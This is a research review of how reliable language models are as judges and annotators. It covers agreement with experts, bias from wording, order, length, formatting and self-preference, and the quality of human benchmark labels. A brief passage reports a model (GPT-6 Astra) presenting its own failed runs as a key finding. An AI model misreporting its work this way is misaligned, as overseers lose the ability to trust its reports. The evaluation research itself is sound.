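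The first five rows, from Buckley and colleagues, show the best of the three leading judges for each task. A researcher without physicians' scores could not have known which judge that was. The choice made a large difference on the landmark cases, where Gemini matched the physicians but GPT-5 agreed with them only 30% of the time and Claude 28%. No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude's average score was 17 points below the physicians' on the case conferences and 4 points above it on the emergency cases, so no fixed correction would work for both.

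Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points and reached the level of agreement among physicians on three of the five tasks. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead gave mixed results, and on one task agreement fell from 76% to 67%.

On the German exam answers, the best judge matched the physicians' consensus about as well as a physician did. Its labels had a kappa of 0.69 with the consensus of all ten physicians, and Philipp and colleagues got 0.71 when they compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine. Pairs of physicians had a lower average kappa of 0.61, but a consensus is easier to match than one colleague, so 0.71 is the fairer standard for the judge. The weakest judge, a small open model, reached only 0.33.

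The physicians could also decline to mark an answer outside their expertise. The typical physician did so for 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. The two best judges had the same option but never used it. A hospital that wanted to send uncertain cases to a physician could not rely on these judges to identify them.

In the legal study, raw agreement was 88%, and when the judge and people disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. People accepted 72% of the answers. The judge rejected about 15% of these, sometimes because they were correct but underspecified, but it accepted only about 3% of the answers that people had rejected. These shares give a kappa of 0.74. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), by contrast, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician about how answers handled uncertainty, which would make a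 medical system look safer than that clinician thought it was.

Other comparisons with experts show middling agreement. *LexRubric* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.59 between a model judge and three legal experts, and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports 0.65 between a model judge and physicians. Agreement can also vary by criterion within a single task. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately.

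### Correct rankings and wrong scores

The business study is a modern example of how a judge can rank systems correctly but score answers differently from experts. The judge, DeepSeek, put the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences between them. On a five-point scale, the experts' averages ran from 3.04 for the weakest model to 4.14 for the strongest, and the judge's from 2.72 to 4.54. On the checklist of points that each answer should cover, the judge credited GPT-5.5 with 51% and the experts with 58%. Arnal and colleagues counted a task as solved if the answer covered at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the scale. A judge that scores differently from the experts would therefore pass different answers, even if it ranked the models perfectly.

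The judge also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the judge's more spread-out scores, but spread alone can't explain it, because Kendall's tau depends only on order. More likely, each expert's ranking reflects personal taste as well as quality, while the judge's stays closer to the overall order of the six models. If so, even a judge that ignored the answers and ranked the models by reputation might do well on this measure. The experts' ratings are still useful despite their disagreement, because across 413 questions they separated every model from the next with high statistical confidence.

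Some researchers check a judge against other judges instead, which is much cheaper. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models on legal tasks almost identically, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but judges can make the same mistake, as the four lenient ones did in the medical study.

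Language models can also take the same side when human experts disagree. Akarajaradwong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam to three trained examiners and 26 models. On ten answers, where the official grading rules were clear, all 29 raters gave similar marks. On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Twenty-two models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none consistently matched the third examiner's marks. A developer who selects a judge for its agreement with a panel of examiners will likewise favour the majority's reading.

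## Experiments that change wording, order or authorship

The result of comparing a model with human raters depends on who the raters are. A controlled experiment can find some of the model's errors without human labels. The researcher changes something that should not affect the label, such as a word in the prompt or the order of two answers, keeps everything else the same, and counts how often the model's label changes.

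If each text has one correct label and two prompts lead a model to label 20% of texts differently, at least one of the two labels is wrong for each of those texts. The two prompts' error rates must therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one prompt must produce wrong labels for at least 10% of the texts. This can be calculated without knowing which labels are wrong. Both labels may be defensible when a text is ambiguous, but the model's choice between them still shouldn't depend on which synonym the prompt uses.

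Passing a test of whether scores stay stable proves much less than failing it, since a judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would always pass. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) therefore tested 26 models that rate answers about pictures, using some changes that should not affect the score and others that should lower it. Adding an irrelevant picture to a text-only task hardly affected GPT-5.1's scores (0.96, where 1 means no change). Replacing the picture an answer was about with a black image also lowered its scores by only 19% of the possible amount. Gemini 3 Pro was about as stable in the first test (0.95), but its scores fell by 91% of the possible amount in the second. GPT-5.1's stability is therefore poor evidence that it was checking the answers against the pictures.

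### Ten wordings of one instruction

Reiss applied this design to ChatGPT in April 2023, asking it to decide whether each of 234 texts from German-language websites was news. One instruction followed the codebook that human coders had used, and nine shorter ones conveyed the same basic task. Reiss ran every combination of text and instruction ten times at a temperature of 0.25 and ten times at 1, which took 46,800 requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and cost $152.

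The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of labels in each comparison. In the right-hand column, each label is the majority answer from several runs.

| What changed | Alpha, single runs | Alpha, majority of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, temperature 0.25 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Nothing, temperature 1 | below 0.8 | 0.85 (five runs) |
| Temperature, from 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 (ten runs) |
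| "Classify" replaced by "rate" | 0.6 or lower | 0.6 or lower |

Across all 45 pairs of instructions, alpha for single runs averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.70, so no pair reached the 0.8 that content analysts ask for. Nine of those pairs match the long codebook version with a short one, so they differ in the amount of guidance as well as the wording. The pair that differed only in "classify" and "rate" is a better test of wording alone, but the two words may not have been quite interchangeable, because the prompt specified an answer "on a scale ranging from 0 to 1" and "rate" could have led the model to give a score in between. Reiss thinks a human coder would hardly have noticed the difference.

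Taking the majority of repeated runs helped in every comparison, but it helped much more with differences in temperature than with differences in wording. Suppose that for one text, a prompt returns "news" 70% of the time. Two single runs then agree 58% of the time, and two majorities of five runs agree 73% of the time, because pooling cancels some of the randomness. If a second wording returns "news" only 30% of the time for the same text, single runs with the two wordings agree 42% of the time, but majorities of five agree only 27% of the time. Pooling makes each prompt's most frequent label more likely to be the result, so two prompts with different most frequent labels disagree more often.

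Reiss did not compare the model's labels with human ones, because the human coders had seen screenshots and the model received only text. The experiment therefore shows that many labels were unreliable, but not which prompt was best.

### Stable averages and unstable labels

Other studies from 2023 found models much less sensitive to such changes. Chiang and Lee varied the instructions and the temperature for their story ratings, and the model still rated the human-written stories higher, although its scores changed somewhat. In the 27 tasks that Pangakis and colleagues replicated, revising the instructions brought small gains, and changing the temperature made no clear difference.

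These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Reiss checked whether each text kept its label, while Chiang and Lee looked at averages over 200 stories, and Pangakis and colleagues at overall performance on a task. An average can stay the same while individual labels change in both directions. Two prompts that are each 85% accurate on a yes-or-no task could give the same label to every text, or they could err on entirely different texts and disagree on 30% of them.

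Consistency also depends on the model. Pangakis and colleagues used GPT-4, and when Reiss tried some of the least consistent prompts on GPT-4 by hand, the answers were much steadier, though not perfectly so. Reiss's texts were also unusually messy, full of menus and other leftovers from web pages. The alpha of 0.43 is therefore a poor guide to how consistently a current model would label clean texts with a full codebook. Anyone can still run two or three paraphrases of a prompt on a few hundred texts and count the labels that change. This check is worthwhile because a rewording that shifts labels mostly in one direction can change a study's findings.

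### Order, length and formatting

The obvious experiment with model judges is to swap the order of the two answers they compare. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-bench twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
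|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining cases are answers in the wrong format. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude favoured the first answer only 11.2% of the time and the second 28.7% of the time, which suggests that part of its preference had been for the label "Assistant A". The test is hard, since people could not always have told such similar answers apart either. But a judge that cannot tell them apart can declare a tie, and these judges often picked the first answer instead.

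To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so that a list of five points became a repetitive list of ten. Claude and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they did not simply fail to compare the answers.

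Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran similar tests on five judges from four companies, all released in 2024 or 2025. In each test, a fair judge should declare a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the tested feature minus the share in which it chose the other answer. A score of 0 is neutral, and 1 means the judge always chose the answer with the feature.

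| Judge | Preference for a longer answer with no new facts | Preference for markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Markdown is the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with markdown to the same content without it. Human readers may like markdown too, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, though two people are a small sample.

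The length results differ so much between judges that we can no longer safely generalise that models prefer longer answers. The judges that favoured padding also did not ignore content. Given a complete text and the same text cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Preference for the first answer had almost vanished, with every judge scoring 0.04 or less. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible, but the test used identical answers. Zheng and colleagues' judges had also handled identical answers well, yet failed when the answers were only similar. Other results in Soumik's study suggest that order still matters. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged real pairs in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as ties, 32.8% of the pairs ended as ties. A better prompt cut that to 12.5%, so many of the ties were probably verdicts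 that changed with the order. Such a judge does not consistently favor one position, but order can still affect its verdict on a close pair.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for cues that mislead judges, beyond the length, order and formatting that researchers had thought to test. One model rewrites the worse of two answers to add a possible cue, such as novelty, while keeping it wrong. If the judge then makes more mistakes, the program keeps the cue. Across seven small open judges, the cues it kept raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points on mathematics. The average is inflated because the program discarded every cue that did not raise errors on the same test questions. Still, such cues were easy to find, and larger models in the same family had fewer of them. The program found 48 for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion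 parameters and 19 for the one with 14 billion.

### A judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether model judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the differences were small and the data limited, they could not tell whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. They found a controlled test hard to design, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

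One possible explanation for models' preference for their own output is that they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, tested how well models recognised their own summaries of news articles and what scores they gave those summaries. GPT-4 was much better at recognition than two weaker models, and recognition and self-preference were correlated.

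Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word, as it usually can in its own writing. Most of the judges they could measure favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of them, the effect was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. If their explanation is right, a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them. They could not test this on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

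GPT-4's bias score in the study by Wataoka and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate bias from real quality. The study used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which one answer was GPT-4's own. GPT-4 agreed with human voters in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer and in 42.5% when they preferred the other one. The bias score is the difference, 0.52. By the study's own counts, however, people chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of the 2,238 pairs, and GPT-4 chose it in 90%. A judge that made a fair number of mistakes and leaned towards the usual winner when unsure would get a high score without favouring answers because they were its own.

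Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to control for such mistakes. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for it anyway. Then they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and measured again. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

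self-preference = P(vote for own poor answer) − P(vote for another model's equally poor answer)

In repeats of four earlier studies, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Many corrected figures fell below zero, though, and an average over them hides the bias that remains elsewhere. The results for one family of models, Qwen2.5, on general requests to a chatbot show what can get lost:

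| Size of judge (parameters) | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge appears the most biased in the middle column because it was guessing. The largest made the fewest mistakes, and about half of them were real self-preference. This trend may not hold generally, because the experiment covered one model family on one dataset and relied on a vote of three other models to decide which answers were worse. Still, it supports the warning in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) that developers may trust a biased judge because they mistake its ability for objectivity.

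The most direct way to test the effect of authorship is to change the stated author. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not used such a direct manipulation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task in which models made selections instead of generating text, which avoids most differences in style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, judges gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, even when the labels were false.

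Both explanations therefore seem partly right. A judge can favour its own writing because the style is familiar, even when nobody has named the author, and a belief about authorship can shift the score when there are no stylistic cues. Hiding the author's name addresses only the second effect, and it is impossible when a model reviews work it has just done in the same conversation.

Self-preference matters in practice if models are to check their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning a research project, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models and four others all fell short of that standard, so their work still needs checking.

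A model may also approve its own bad work without favouring itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that misses such a flaw when writing a report may well miss it when grading one, whoever wrote it. Showing the model an equally flawed report by a different model, as in Roytburg and colleagues' test, would separate poor judgement from self-preference. The distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to let a model approve its own work, because the model approves the bad report in both cases.

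### What each remedy fixes

Swapping the order of the answers removes the effect of a consistent preference for one position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders. They also suggest assigning the order at random, so that the preference cancels out over many comparisons. Random assignment requires no extra judgments, but it leaves single verdicts as unreliable as before.

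Among other remedies, Soumik tested judging each pair in both orders and again counting conflicting verdicts as ties. The figures below show how often each judge matched the reference verdict, with results for 400 MT-bench pairs before the slash and for about 200 LLMBar pairs after it. The MT-bench reference is a human vote, which may be a tie. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

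| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.0% / 84.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 82.0% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 60.0% / 74.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
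| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 64.0% / 71.9% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 67.2% / 58.5% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |

Judging in both orders helped a little on MT-bench but hurt every judge on LLMBar. If a judge reverses its verdict when the order changes, a single call is right about half the time, but judging in both orders produces a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar. GPT-4o lost 11 points, which implies that it reversed itself on roughly 22% of the pairs, assuming that the better answer came first about half the time. A developer who must have a winner loses correct verdicts this way, but one who can send ties to a person learns which pairs need attention.

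Pooling repeated runs, as in Reiss's experiment, reduces only random variation. It is most useful at high temperatures and for borderline texts. It doesn't remove a bias in the prompt or the judge, because repeated runs share that bias.

A rubric states the criteria, so a judge doesn't have to guess whether accuracy matters more than style. In Soumik's tests, a general rubric with five criteria had little effect by itself, though it lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by eight points. Step-by-step reasoning helped more, especially for Claude. Combining it with the rubric and showing the answers in both orders gave the best MT-bench results for three of the five judges. Differences of less than four or five points on MT-bench may be due to chance.

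With all three remedies, Claude's agreement with people on MT-bench rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. With reasoning alone, that preference fell to 0.49. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges using rubrics still favour models from their own developer.

Panels of different models go further than repeated runs, because different models make some different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

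σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Five judges cut the variance to a fifth if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to three fifths if ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can cut it below half. A panel also dilutes self-preference if its members come from different developers. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on texts that are unusually predictable to it, which would target the familiarity effect directly, but they did not test the idea.

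Averaging the scores of several judges does not remove a bias they all share. Some of Soumik's five judges preferred longer answers and others preferred shorter ones, so their length-bias scores partly cancel out. The average is 0.18, less than half the worst judge's score. All five preferred markdown, and their scores for that bias average 0.53. A panel of these judges would give steadier verdicts but still favor bullet points. To remove that preference, a developer would have to strip the formatting before the judges see the answers, as Soumik recommends.

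## How good the human benchmark is

Controlled experiments can show that a model judge is inconsistent, but researchers still need human ratings to find out whether its scores match what people think. Those ratings are an uncertain standard because people make mistakes, they disagree (sometimes for good reasons), and some crowd workers now get their answers from a chatbot.

### One judge and two panels

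Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, with two groups of people who had rated the same texts. The texts come from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 summarising programs produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives correlations averaged over the four qualities.

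| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.55 |
| Judge with the crowd workers' average | 0.04 |
| Experts' average with the crowd workers' average | 0.04 |
| One expert with the other two | 0.76 |
| One crowd worker with the other four | 0.62 |

A developer would think the judge fairly good if they had only the experts' ratings, but worthless if they had only the crowd's. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the poor match with the crowd. As the judge model's size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd's never rose above about 0.05.

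Carelessness doesn't explain the result either, since careless raters would not have agreed with one another. The crowd's reliability, the correlation expected between its average ratings and those of a second, similar crowd, was about 0.83. Researchers often correct for noisy ratings by dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability, which here leaves the correlation at about 0.04 (0.04 / 0.91).

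The crowd's ratings were reliable but useless for comparing the programs. The same would be true if every rater gave all summaries of a football report a 5 and all summaries of a tax report a 2, whichever program wrote them. Differences between the programs accounted for 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce.

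It is unclear what the crowd workers were responding to. The source article accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation in their ratings. With 100 articles, chance alone would produce about 6%, so most of the workers' agreement remains unexplained. The numbers would be much the same if someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article. Recomputing alpha, as Narayanan did to check the data, would not reveal such a mistake.

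The panels also worked differently. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers rated once, on their own, and their alpha was 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' in the first round. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. Research on machine translation suggests that the split is not unique to SummEval. Freitag, Foster and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators and crowd workers ranked translation systems quite differently, and that some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did.

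### Pooled ratings and held-out people

Even with a suitable panel, the comparison favours the model judge if researchers compare its ratings with a pooled label, such as the median of several ratings, but compare people's single ratings with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters when models rate programmers' work.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose three people each label yes-or-no items correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of items:

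0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Their majority vote is correct 89.6% of the time, because two correct labels outvote one mistake. A judge that is also correct 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, agrees with the majority on 74% of items:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.74

The judge appears to beat the human raters by six points, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A judge that was correct only 73% of the time would still agree with the majority on 68% of items, which is as often as the raters agree with each other. The fair comparison is with a fourth person of the same ability, who would also agree with the majority on 74% of items. He et al. approximate this by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. The alternative annotator test, a formal procedure for deciding whether a model can replace people, also holds out one person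 at a time.

Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*, compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on seven tasks. One task, which used labels that Snow and colleagues had collected in 2008, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. ChatGPT was correct 85.9% of the time and the average worker 83.7%, but the majority vote of ten workers was correct 91.9% of the time. ChatGPT beat the average worker on all seven tasks and the workers' pooled answers on four, including a quiz on the meaning of Chinese words.

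He and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies, using the judge that had done best in each. All figures in the table are alphas. A commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a code change.

| What people and judges rated | People with one another | Judge with pooled label | Held-out person with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of code summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Content of code summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
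| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the judge no longer seems better than people once a held-out person takes the same test. The human lead on readability could be due to chance, since the study had only 124 pieces of code. Each code summary had three raters, so a held-out person's rating was compared with the median of only two others, which removes little noise.

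Language model judges often seem to do best on the items that people dispute most. On the half of the commit messages whose explanations raters disagreed about most, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's alpha with one another was 0.40. A held-out person reached 0.57, and the difference between that and GPT-4's 0.63 could be chance.

A held-out person is not enough, however, when researchers use the same ratings to choose the disputed items and to measure human agreement. If a researcher selects the yes-or-no items on which two people disagree, the two will have zero agreement on those items by construction. A third rater, even one who tosses a coin, will match one of them on every item and so look better than both.

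He and colleagues tested for this on the code summaries by putting a person in the judge's place. On the Python summaries that divided all three raters, GPT-4-turbo had led the held-out human by 0.43. The researchers then selected summaries on which two raters disagreed and treated the third rater as the judge. This person led the other two by 0.39, while GPT-4-turbo led them by 0.30 on the same summaries, so its advantage is not evidence of better judgement. With more raters, a cleaner method is to have one group select the disputed items and another supply the human benchmark. With this method, GPT-4's lead on the commit messages, which had six raters, shrank to 0.03.

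A researcher can also give disputed items less weight. He et al. propose a score based on the distance between the judge's rating and each person's. A score of 0 means the judge is as far from people's ratings as random scoring would be, and 1 means it is as close to them as people are to one another. An item gets more weight the more closely people agree on it, compared with random scoring. A summary that three people rate 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight. GPT-4 scored 0.75 when rating how commit messages described what had changed and 0.87 when rating how they explained why.

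Newer models did not do consistently better. On the explanations in commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.60 to 0.64 with the pooled label, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. The comparison favours GPT-4, because the original study had chosen it and its prompt as the best of several on this benchmark, and the newer models used the same prompt. The newer models are also much better programmers than GPT-4, so some of their disagreement with the volunteers who rated the messages may be justified. Comparing a model with a held-out person measures how closely the model agrees with the panel, so it cannot determine whether the model or the panel is right.

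### Errors in established datasets

When a model disagrees with a human label, someone has to check the label again to find out which is right. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did this for four well-known datasets in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*. Each item pairs a source with a short text, and the label records whether the text is consistent with the source. In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text was "She is the nominee in 2016". The dataset labelled the text inconsistent.

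Four models, each with four prompts, labelled 160 items from each dataset. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either answer, then discussed the items they disagreed on.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
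| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The researchers sided with the models in just under half of the disagreements, and in more than two thirds of those where the models were over 95% confident. A confident disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a label, but not to change it without checking.

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier, fell from second to eighth, and its accuracy dropped from 76% to 73%, probably because it had learnt some of the errors in the datasets' training labels. Removing or reversing the most suspicious training labels improved such classifiers by up to 4%.

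The procedure favoured the models because Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the items on which the models disagreed with the label. Any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators remained, so the error rates in the table are probably too low. Every correction moved towards the models' answer, and GPT-4 was one of the four models used to select the items, so its ten-point gain is probably too large. Some of the errors were also matters of opinion, since the two researchers agreed only moderately before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.49.

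New crowd labels would not have solved the problem. Nahum and colleagues had three MTurk workers label each of 400 items and rejected obviously poor work, but the workers' agreement (kappa) was still only 0.07.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Since 2023 there has been a further reason to doubt crowd labels, which is that workers may be using language models to produce them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar per summary to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They also trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries as synthetic, or 15 with a stricter threshold, so they estimated that 33 to 46% were produced with a language model.

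The classifier was very accurate in testing, and at the stricter threshold it marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But with only 46 summaries, the confidence intervals for the two estimates run from 20% to 61%. The researchers had also chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the estimates are a poor guide to how often workers use a chatbot to choose a label. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used a model on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use a model and blocking copy and paste cut the estimate by about half. The workers who were asked not to use one also left out more of the essential keywords.

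Later research has counted different things:

- Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked research participants whether they used AI to help answer open-ended questions.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI.
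- Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. They also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them to records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Participants who reported using AI for open-ended answers | 34% |
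| Participants flagged in the drone survey, MTurk | 84% |
| Participants flagged in the drone survey, Prolific | 8% |
| Prolific workers who said they had ever used AI on a study | 11% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific who had ever done so, from their histories | 68% |
| The same users' submissions that involved ChatGPT | 1% |

The last two rows are consistent because most workers had tried ChatGPT on a study but few used it regularly. 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% is probably somewhat too low for these workers, since three quarters of them also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not have. Even if the true figure were several times higher, humans would still have produced most Prolific data. The MTurk result comes from only 49 people, two fifths of whom had closely related internet addresses and may not have been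 working independently, but the gap between the platforms is far too wide to be chance.

Workers also use AI on tasks other than writing. Over half of the assisted submissions in the ChatGPT histories involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the kinds of response annotators give. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions clearly forbade AI.

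If workers copy labels from a chatbot, a model annotator will look better than it is. Suppose a model agrees with real people on 70% of items and with another chatbot on 95%. Its measured agreement is still about 70% when 1% of the supposedly human labels come from chatbots, but rises to 91% when 84% do.

However, people who paste in chatbot text may not consult the chatbot about a multiple-choice question. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. All the chatbots Xu and Malkin tried passed it, so the suspected users had probably clicked without reading. The near-random labels that Nahum and colleagues got from MTurk also look more like careless clicking than copying, because workers who consulted good chatbots would have agreed more. Careless labels make a model look worse than it is, so a researcher who doesn't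 know how the workers produced their labels can't tell whether the benchmark makes the model look too good or too bad.

### Differences between groups

Even careful annotators who use no AI disagree about some texts, and their ratings can vary with their backgrounds. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that ratings of politeness and offensiveness differed significantly by annotators' gender, age and education, and most of all by age. On such tasks, the majority label depends on who is on the panel. Treating minority labels as errors would discard information about how different readers understand the text.

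Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whose ratings models match. They used 7,210 texts that 971 annotators of known gender, age, race and education had rated on five-point scales for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. For each text, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from each group. Their score depends on how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other:

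similarity = 1 − (average number of steps moved / 4)

The 23 open models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, and college-educated annotators better than those with less education. They matched men and women equally well. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the scale. The gap was nearly twice as large for models without that training.

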